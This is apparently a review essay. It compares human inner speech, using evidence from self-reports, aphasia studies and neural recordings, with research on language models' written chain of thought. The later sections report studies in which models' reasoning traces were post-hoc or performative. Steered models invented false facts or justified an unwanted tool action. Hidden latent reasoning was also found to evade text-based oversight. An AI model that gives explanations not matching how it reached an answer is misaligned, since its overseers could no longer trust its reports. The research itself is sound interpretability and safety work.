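Popular articles often say that 5 to 10% of people have no inner voice. The figure seems to come from the University of Copenhagen's press release about Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, but the press release gives no basis for it. The paper contains no such estimate, and its groups could not provide one because the researchers chose the cut-offs. The university wrote that these people "do not have the same experience of an inner voice", which could include people with a faint one, but BrainFacts' *Scientists Explore Why Some People Can’t Imagine Sounds* describes them as having no inner voice at all. Nedergaard told BBC Science Focus that researchers still need to find out how common a complete absence is.

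Anauralia, the inability to imagine sounds, is a related trait with a better prevalence estimate. *Anauralia and aphantasia* (Lambert and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.8% in a representative survey of 32,784 New Zealanders, but that figure doesn't measure inner speech. Zoé Schelp, who surveyed 344 people with different levels of inner speech and auditory imagery, explains in the University of Auckland's *Uncovering the secrets of the 'silent mind'* (2026) that people who lack one often lack the other, but not always. Nedergaard and Lupyan likewise note that many people who report no inner speech can imagine music. Neither percentage is therefore a usable estimate of how many people think without inner speech.

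### What this means for deliberation

Alderson-Day and Pearson (2023), in *What can neurodiversity tell us about inner speech, and vice versa?*, argue that variation in inner speech challenges the claim that it is crucial to higher cognition. The strength of this challenge depends on what "inner speech" means. If it means words that people are aware of, the claim looks wrong. Koski can apparently search for lost keys without such words, and people who report few of them do sums and switch between rules about as well as anyone else.

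If the claim also covers language that people don't notice, as Gauker's does, questionnaires can't refute it. Nedergaard and Lupyan say their measurements cannot distinguish people who lack the underlying process from people who are unaware of it. But defenders of this version can't cite the voice in their own head as evidence that thinking needs words, because on their view the thinking could go on just as well without the voice.

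We can also learn little about deliberation in the ordinary sense from the four tasks, since none required people to weigh up options or plan several steps ahead. The lower group did worse on the tasks about words, which involved either remembering a list of them or comparing their sounds. This weakness could still affect a decision when the relevant information arrives in words. Koski reports forgetting the second step of a set of instructions by the time someone gives the third. Someone with this difficulty might choose well between two flats after walking around them, but need to write down the terms of each lease if an agent lists them over the phone.

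## Evidence from aphasia and brain recordings

People who report little inner speech may still use language without noticing it. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage (usually from a stroke), allows a more direct test of whether thinking requires language. If someone with severe aphasia can still solve a problem, solving it doesn't require the language abilities they have lost.

### Arithmetic and rules without grammar

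Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom. When matching a sentence such as "The lion killed the man" to one of two pictures, they were right between 32% and 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet they could still add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could also solve problems with nested brackets and problems where order matters, as it does in the lion sentence, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

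Adults therefore don't need grammar for arithmetic, but they might still need words. All three men matched about 90% of spoken words to the right picture, but number words were harder for some of them. One man, S.A., matched fewer than half of the spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits, so he probably didn't calculate by saying numbers to himself. But the men could write intermediate steps on paper, so they had little need to rehearse them in their heads.

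Mental arithmetic may depend more on words. In *Beyond language* (2026), people with logopenic primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that mainly impairs finding words and repeating sentences, did much worse than healthy people at mental addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They were not reliably worse at recognising digits or comparing quantities. This fits the idea that people silently rehearse interim totals, but the disease may also damage brain areas that handle numbers.

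At 78, S.A. took part in another study with G.S., a 50-year-old man with similar language problems. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, showed the two men lists of numbers before and after a hidden rule had changed them. The rule might be to reverse the list or to add 2 to every number, and the men had to apply it to new lists. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither man's score differed significantly from those of healthy people of a similar age. They also completed 25 and 26 of 30 patterns of shapes, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. Kean and colleagues cite a report by Varley and Siegal (2000) of a patient with severe grammatical loss who could still reason about causes.

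Two patients are enough to challenge the claim that nobody can find abstract rules without grammar, but not to show how other people usually find those rules. The study also left out the purest test of deduction, because that test uses sentences the men could not have understood.

### When language and reasoning decline together

Results differ in larger groups of patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people with and without aphasia after a left-sided stroke. The first three tasks below included 37 people with aphasia and 23 without, and the card-sorting task included 46 with and 35 without.

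| Task | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |
| Card sorts completed, out of 6 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Baldo and colleagues treat the story-ordering task as a test of reasoning and the missing-detail task as mainly a test of perception. After they adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury, the groups differed significantly on the story-ordering task (p = 0.04) but not on the missing-detail task (p = 0.24). They conclude that language helps people reason.

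The contrast between these two tasks is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Before the adjustment, the groups differed by 1.2 standard deviations on the story and 1.1 on the missing detail. More of the people with aphasia scored in the clearly impaired range on the missing detail (18.9%) than on the story (13.5%). It is therefore uncertain whether aphasia was associated with a specific problem in reasoning.

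The injuries in the picture study also differed greatly in size, averaging 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others. Adjusting statistically for such a large difference relies heavily on assumptions about how damage affects scores, and it doesn't account for where the damage is. Kean and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so one stroke can damage both. Language and reasoning would then decline together even if neither depended on the other. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) notes that roughly 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and that the trouble is worst in people who have lost nearly all language. Damage to neighbouring areas could explain this pattern too.

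Baldo and colleagues reasonably object that most of the patients in the single-patient studies had lost grammar but still understood many words. In their own card-sorting study, the seven people with the kinds of aphasia that most impair comprehension completed at most one sort each, while many people whose main problems were with grammar and speaking did well. Baldo and colleagues therefore agree that reasoning doesn't depend on grammar, but suspect that it suffers when people can no longer produce meaningful inner speech. The story task fits this view less well, because one person with severe comprehension problems scored 70%, above the average for stroke patients without aphasia.

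Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Card sorting, in which the rule changes without warning, also became harder for healthy adults under suppression, so words may help with it. In the number task, the examples stay on paper. People may be able to discover a rule without words but still benefit from a verbal reminder of which rule applies. Giving S.A. and G.S. the card-sorting test would help settle this.

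Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman called Chelsea, whose language deficit did not come from brain damage. She was born with severe hearing loss and had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She was average or better at finding missing details and copying patterns with blocks, but did badly at putting stories in order. On another test, she solved all the items that needed only visual matching, but only 20% of those that required relating several features. Her lack of language may have hindered her reasoning, but she had also missed all formal schooling. Her case concerns what people need in order to learn to reason, whereas S.A. had learned to reason long before he lost his grammar.

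### Inner speech after a stroke

Inner speech may remain in a person who cannot speak and be impaired in one who speaks fairly well. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) asked 11 people with aphasia and 12 healthy people to judge silently whether the names of paired pictures rhymed. The people with aphasia averaged 21.6 correct out of 40, close to the 20 expected from guessing, while the healthy group averaged 36.4. When an experimenter said pairs of words aloud, the people with aphasia averaged 8.7 correct out of 10. One of them scored 51 out of 60 for naming objects and judged 9 of the 10 spoken pairs correctly, but only 17 of the 40 silent ones.

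Being able to name objects and recognise rhymes is therefore not enough to do the silent task. Failing it doesn't prove that a person lacks inner speech, because the task requires finding two names, remembering both and comparing them, and a person could fail at any of these steps. Scores on the silent task also had almost no correlation with naming (−0.03), but most participants scored close to chance, so luck accounted for much of the variation in their scores and could have hidden a real link. Better evidence that silent and spoken abilities can be impaired separately comes from an earlier study that Langland-Hassan and colleagues describe, in which some patients judged rhymes well silently but badly when they read the words aloud, while others showed the reverse.

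Self-reports also suggest that inner speech often survives aphasia. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, 23 adults reported inner speech at more than 78% of the moments sampled, most commonly for remembering, planning and motivating themselves. How often they reported it was unrelated to the severity of their aphasia. But only four had moderate aphasia, and the rest had mild aphasia or scored too well for a clear diagnosis, so the survey provides little evidence about people like S.A. Baldo and colleagues did not measure their patients' inner speech, so their explanation remains untested.

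### The language network during reasoning

Brain imaging can show whether healthy people use language areas when they reason. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of brain cells. Because the position of the language areas varies from person to person, Kean and colleagues first located them in each of 29 adults by scanning them as they read sentences and lists of made-up words. They defined each person's language network as the areas that responded more to the sentences than to the lists. They then measured the same areas while 17 people did the number lists and shape puzzles and 23 did syllogisms.

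In an easy syllogism, people read that if a block is large, it isn't yellow, and that the block is large. They then judged whether it followed that the block isn't yellow. A harder one began with the same rule but added that the block is yellow, and people judged whether it followed that the block isn't large. The table gives the network's average response as a percentage change from its level when people looked at a fixed point.

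| Task | Simpler version | Harder version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Made-up words: 0.74 | Sentences: 2.29 | 1.55 |
| Number lists | Applying a known rule: 0.14 | Finding the rule: 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Shape puzzles | Easy: −0.22 | Hard: −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Syllogisms | Easy: 1.94 | Hard: 1.89 | −0.04 |

Finding a rule in the number lists raised the response slightly but reliably (p = 0.02), while the differences for shapes and syllogisms could be chance. The results for number lists and shapes are the most convincing, because the network was less active throughout than when people read made-up words. The syllogism result is weaker evidence because people had to read the syllogisms, which kept the network active in both versions. The comparison shows only that the network was not reliably more active when the inference was harder. If people silently repeated the premises equally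 often in both versions, subtracting one response from the other would hide the repetition.

Other areas did respond to the reasoning. Number lists and shape puzzles activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active in many difficult tasks. Syllogisms activated different frontal and parietal areas, and *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) describes a frontal network for such problems, distinct from both the language and multiple demand networks. Earlier studies also found little response in the language network during mental arithmetic and code reading, even though programming languages borrow words such as "if" and "return". *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that reading code draws on some of the same frontal and parietal areas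 as logic.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people carry out logic in sentences. They fit the view of Fedorenko and Piantadosi, who worked on the study, that language is mainly for communication. But functional MRI can miss brief activity, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge, and inner speech also involves areas outside the language network that handle the sounds of words and the movements of the mouth. Kean and colleagues criticise suppression experiments on these grounds, arguing that repeating a syllable occupies the speech areas rather than the language network. Their own study has a related limitation, because someone who silently repeats a digit may be using speech areas that they did not measure. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people silently repeating syllables and found more activity in speech motor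 areas when the inner voice felt louder.

Kean and colleagues accept that words, like digits and diagrams, can help people offload intermediate results. Their evidence therefore counts much more against the view that logical reasoning takes place in language than against the view that people use words to keep track of their reasoning.

The language network may be active during a nonverbal task without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responds when people interpret events without words, but that they can do so without the network. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) scanned native signers while they solved illustrated puzzles and while they watched stories in Japanese Sign Language, looking for activity shared by the two tasks. Overlap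 in such a study would not show whether solving the puzzles depends on language.

### Reading silent words from motor cortex

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded directly from speech areas of the motor cortex in four people who had lost clear speech, or all speech, through a stroke or the nerve disease ALS. The electrodes had been implanted as part of a trial of communication devices. Imagining a word produced a pattern of activity similar to that of trying to say it, but weaker. When one participant, T12, imagined saying one of seven words, a program identified the word 73% of the time, compared with 98% when she tried to say it aloud. Guessing would be correct 14% of the time.

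Three participants then imagined whole sentences that appeared on a screen. The program got 14 to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, it got 26 to 54% wrong. Some of the accuracy came from software that favours likely sequences of words.

These participants had been told to use inner speech. *The multifaceted nature of inner speech* (2025) reports that inner speech on request activates a left frontal area more strongly, while spontaneous inner speech involves an area for hearing. Kunz and colleagues therefore also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to move a joystick in those directions after they disappeared. The program could identify the arrow in each position better than chance from activity in a speech area. It could not do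 this with only one arrow or when T12 had to reproduce a drawing made of three lines, so the signal probably didn't come from planning hand movements. In a second participant, T16, the effect was weaker and appeared only during the response.

The signal was stronger when the researchers told T12 to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to picture them. She made no mistakes with either method, so she didn't need words to remember three arrows, even though the recordings show that she used them. Words might have helped her with a longer sequence.

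In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. The program, restricted to number words and choosing each one independently, produced numbers that tended to rise during the count, by 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16. A perfect record of counting one by one would rise by 1 per word. The numbers did not rise during imagined sentences. This is good evidence that both participants counted silently, but it doesn't show that the silent count produced their answers, just as finding information in a language model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. An error in the silent count that carried through to the answer would be more persuasive. If someone silently said "five" twice and then gave a total that was one too low, they were probably relying on the silent words to keep count.

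Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite quotation from a film. The program detected more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. Such recordings can therefore pick up a silent count or a short list, but not yet the words someone uses while weighing a decision.

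## Experiments that remove, cut short or replace a model's written reasoning

Researchers can test what a model's chain of thought contributes to its answer by removing the text, cutting it short, replacing it with meaningless text, or altering the network's internal states while the model writes.

### Answering with no written steps

The simplest test is to make the model answer without writing any reasoning first. Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026) did this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using prompts and restrictions on the output format. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

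To put the results on a human scale, they estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for questions that the model gets right half the time. They fitted a curve that we can write as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)),

where t is the human solve time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to match the model's results. The chance of success is 50% when a = b log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. With a horizon of 3 minutes and b = 1, for example, a model would get 73% of 1.5-minute questions right but only 27% of 6-minute ones.

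GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (167 to 691 days).

These numbers depend on the solve times, only some of which came from people. For the rest, Ward and colleagues showed another model, Claude Opus 4.7, examples of real human times and had it estimate how long a person would take. If all of Claude's estimates were double the correct times, the true horizon would be 1.5 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. If Claude overestimated the times only for hard questions, the growth would also look faster than it is. The trend was similar when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, so Claude's errors probably don't explain the growth rate.

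They also measured each question's difficulty without using human completion times, by counting the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this horizon doubled every 437 days.

"Three minutes" is still a loose comparison. The people had a calculator, so they could answer a question full of arithmetic quickly, while the model had to do all of it internally. Other questions tested factual recall, and a model may remember facts that a person has to work out. Reasoning models may also do worse than they could when made to answer immediately, because they rarely have to.

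The horizon measures only how much a model can do without text. Measuring how much the text adds requires having the same model answer the same questions with and without it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made this comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition math problems. The model got 45% right answering immediately and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

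*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and makes little or no difference to most others. Written steps may not be essential even on puzzles designed to prompt a hasty wrong answer. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models told to give the shortest possible answer still solved most of these puzzles, though they gave the tempting wrong answer more often than when they wrote out steps.

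### Filler in place of reasoning

Removing a reasoning trace removes both the information in it and the forward passes the network ran while writing it. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the trace with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The network then processes extra tokens that contain nothing about the problem.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering immediately, but they managed to train a small transformer to use it on a puzzle about lists of two-digit strings. The network had to decide whether any three strings in a list add up to zero in each digit position, ignoring tens. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots as filler, the network reached 100% accuracy on a version of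 the puzzle that it failed without them.

The puzzle suits filler because the work divides easily into separate parts. The network can add one pair of strings at one dot's position and a different pair at another's. The next layer can check whether any third string completes each pair, and the final position collects the results. The network learned to use the dots this way only when its training also included written solutions with independent steps, not when later steps in those solutions used earlier results.

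Later commercial models benefit from filler without special training. Counting to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Using 300 words of dummy Latin text or stating the problem five times worked equally well. With the problem repeated, Opus 4.5 could work out how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (105), but not how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (8).

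The effect varies greatly from model to model. Greenblatt also tested models on computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations per problem:

| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | Problem stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

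Gemini 3 Pro's large drop suggests that counting can distract a model as well as help it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found something similar with Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. Fibonacci numbers raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because each layer can use results only from lower layers, even at earlier positions. In a network with 100 layers, a result from layer 39 at one dot can feed layer 40 at the next dot, but not layer 10. After 300 dots, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is still 100 layers. If the model instead writes three intermediate results and then an answer, the chain can be up to 400 layers long, because the model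 makes four passes and each written result is fed back into the first layer. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers larger and chain of thought to adding layers.

Filler may also help with problems that have a few dependent steps, not only with parallel ones. As a reply to that post points out, if a network can do one step in fewer layers by spreading the work over several dots, it has more layers left for the next step. The whole problem may then fit into a single pass when it otherwise wouldn't.

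In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used chains of equations for one task, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model not specially trained to reason, from 31% to 61% on these problems. They also estimated which number the network was representing at each layer and position. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as in an immediate answer, but spread out over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

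Brauer and colleagues also copied the internal states above the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the answer 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it produced the answer to the first problem. That is the kind of evidence one would want for a workspace, although most of the changes were merely errors. Here the network stored the number in its internal state above a dot that had no meaning itself.

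Extra positions therefore account for about 6 of the 45 points that written reasoning adds for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. Counting to 3,000 gave only 50.2%, so more filler would not close the gap. Most of the benefit seems to require tokens that carry information from one pass to the next, as the theorems on transformers suggest for work with many dependent steps.

### Cutting the reasoning short

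Even if a model needs written steps, it may not need all of them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer at that point. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Suppose confidence after each of five sentences is 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92. The fourth sentence raises it by 0.75, far more than any other. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary.

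Real traces often showed this pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the trace in this model, but after only 13 to 23% in Google's gemma-4-26B. After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer stayed the same.

These results describe only traces in which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They had good reason to, since one can't locate the moment when reasoning helped in a trace where it never did. But we can't learn from the study how often traces help, and its percentages are not averages over all the traces the models write.

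They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random and shifted each up or down by 1 to 5.

| Text left for the model | Same answer, 20% of numbers changed | Same answer, 50% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part up to the boundary, with changes in it | 61% | 27% |
| The whole trace, with changes only after the boundary | 95% | 72% |

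The numbers before the boundary clearly matter, but the comparison exaggerates how much more they matter than the later ones, because the model still had the entire correct solution when the errors came late but only the damaged part, and nothing to repair it with, when they came early. The sentence at the boundary may also state the answer, in which case changing a number there could simply change what the model copies.

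The later text evidently still affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers led the model to give a different answer 28% of the time. This is compatible with the truncation result, because errors in a passage may lead a model to a wrong answer even if it doesn't need the passage. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, but it might still have been worth doing.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut traces short, trained a probe (a small program) to predict the model's final answer from its internal states, and had another language model read each partial trace and report whether it had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the answer from near the beginning, well before the model reading the trace could find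 it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the trace both started near chance and improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. So the models needed a good deal of the text on hard questions but little of it on easy ones.

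Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Scalena and colleagues' choice of traces may explain much of the disagreement. They dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the most redundant text.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks and again found that the task mattered more than the model. At each step, it checked whether the network internally favoured the correct answer and whether the trace had stated it yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, with averages for particular models and tasks ranging from 4% to 92%. The measure is rough because a trace counts as stating the answer as soon as the right words appear, even if they only raise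 it as a possibility.

In most of the mismatches, the model's internal answer had already settled while it was still writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.78). Agreement tended to be lower in the settings where reasoning improved accuracy most. Written reasoning can therefore help a model answer correctly and still be a poor guide to when it reached its answer.

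### Answers that are there before the reasoning

If a probe can predict the answer before the model writes its first word of reasoning, the model may have already decided. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five small models on yes-or-no questions. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for one model, Gemma 2 9B:

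| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the reasoning helped, the harder it was to predict the answer in advance. In the other four models, too, the probe did worst on logic. This agrees with the truncation studies, in which models reached their answers late on hard questions.

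But a successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The probe may instead detect evidence in the question that will later lead to the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore tried to change the answer by steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states before "yes" and "no" answers, and added a multiple of that difference to its states as it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large changes in random directions did.

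The reasoning usually changed to fit the steered answer. In one example, the model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar behaviour in reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with scores above 0.9 before the models generated any reasoning. In one test, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Normally the model's response was that it couldn't play music. With steering towards tool use, its reasoning again included this limitation but justified using the tool anyway, and the model set the volume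 to 100. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and steering direction.

In both studies the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. The results therefore don't establish that the models decide first and then invent reasons. One comparison by Esakkiraja and colleagues suggests that the reasoning did affect the decision. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards using a tool changed 62% of decisions when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but only 29% when it didn't. If the text merely reported a decision already made, writing it should not have made steering so much more effective.

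Cox and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning with other text. Replacing it with three dots changed at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with false reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probe could predict those answers almost perfectly. An early answer is therefore more like a first inclination than a final decision, because the text can still change it even if the model may not need the text to reach it.

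### When writing makes answers worse

Models do worse on some tasks when they reason in writing. In *Mind Your Step*, Liu and colleagues looked for such tasks among those where verbal thinking is known to impair people's performance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three on which chain of thought also lowered models' accuracy: judging from examples whether strings of letters follow hidden rules, recognising a face among others that fit a similar description, and learning categories that have exceptions.

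The face task closely resembles verbal overshadowing in people, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise. A possible explanation for all three tasks is that the examples or images contain more detail than a short description can capture, so a model that has written "the strings usually start with X" may rely on that rule and neglect the other details.

Other failures have no obvious human counterpart. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four examples. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that on common-sense questions, extended reasoning helped models understand what people mean in social situations but hurt them on some trick questions. On those, the models sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned their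 way to a wrong one.

Length may be part of the problem. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as traces get longer. This is weak evidence on its own, because hard questions can cause both long traces and wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence from questions about what other people believe. Long reasoning was associated with failure on these questions, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures.

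These failures count against the idea that traces are only reports, because a report that has no effect on the answer can't make it worse.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Writing out its reasoning lets a network take more steps in a row, and it puts those steps into words. The experiments so far cannot separate the effects of these two features. Some newer models take extra steps without words. In Coconut, one such method, the model feeds its last internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Another method, CODI, trains a model to do in hidden steps the reasoning it would otherwise have done in text.

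*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with ordinary written reasoning and with its own method, PLaT. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems that small models solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Written steps | CODI | Coconut | PLaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 32.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50.0 | 54.6 | 27.5 | 36.2 |
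| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 58.9 | 57.2 | 28.4 | 39.9 |

CODI did better than written reasoning in the two smaller models and slightly worse in the largest. With GPT-2, both hidden methods also needed only about 6 passes per question, compared with 26 for written reasoning. So the intermediate steps don't have to be words, at least for short problems. In PLaT, one part of the system works in hidden vectors, and another turns those vectors into text that never goes back to the first part. The text is designed to report the actual hidden steps and has no role in producing them.

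Two facts limit how far these results generalise. The models learned their hidden steps from written solutions, so they may still need words for learning even if they don't need them afterwards. Such methods also typically use only about 10 hidden steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. On a set of problems with larger numbers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama solved 19.0% with written steps and 13.4% with CODI.

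Another approach runs the same layers several times before producing any output. The model Huginn-3.5B does this 32 times by default. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from the resulting hidden states whether the final answer would be right. It was nearly perfect on simple mathematics and fairly good on programming. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the model is succeeding, although the classifier may partly be detecting which questions are easy.

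A commercial model, OpenAI's Astra, may use the technique, according to a press report cited by Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, Astra can reason for somewhat longer than GPT-4 before it writes, but it still has to write out its reasoning to solve long problems.

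*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes from such evidence that a model's reasoning is mainly in its hidden states. This is true in the sense that the network computes every token internally, and on easy questions it may reach the answer before it writes anything. But the hidden states of a single pass are often not enough. Opus 4.5 gets half as many competition mathematics problems right without written steps.

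### How this compares with blocking inner speech

Making a model answer immediately takes away more than articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word such as "Monday" while they work. The person can still take their time, and their brain can continue to feed earlier results back into later processing. The model loses the extra processing steps as well as the words, so its drop in accuracy doesn't measure what people would lose without inner speech. Models with hidden steps are a closer match because they keep the steps without the words.

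Filler and suppression both replace useful words with irrelevant ones, but saying "Monday" takes up some of a person's limited capacity, while filler gives a model extra room to compute. Suppression experiments also have a control condition, such as foot tapping, and filler experiments have no equally good one. The results with Gemini 3 Pro and with lists of fruit show that researchers need to check whether a particular filler is disruptive, just as they need to check whether one word is harder to repeat than another.

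*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests a shared explanation: a second task hurts people's performance because it keeps interrupting their own chain of thought. This fits the finding that people generally do worse when they do two things at once. It doesn't explain why suppression particularly disrupts switching between adding and subtracting, while more demanding tasks also disrupt simple lists.

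Few studies give people and models the same problem. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) did so with word analogies and found that distracting similarities in meaning hurt the performance of both. The distraction also led people to work through the analogy in sequence. The study leaves open whether thinking step by step helps people and models for the same reason.

Researchers who edit a model's traces have so far mostly tested whether the model uses them as a workspace. Changing numbers in a trace, for example, alters the stored results but leaves reminders such as "now add the tens" intact. Researchers could test whether the model also cues itself by deleting the reminders, keeping every number, and checking whether it still takes the right next step.

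## Influences that people and models leave out of their explanations

Every step of an explanation can be correct even when the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. Researchers detect such omissions by introducing an influence, confirming that it changes the answers, and checking whether the explanations mention it.

In studies of language models, the result is usually a disclosure rate:

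disclosure rate = influenced answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all influenced answers.

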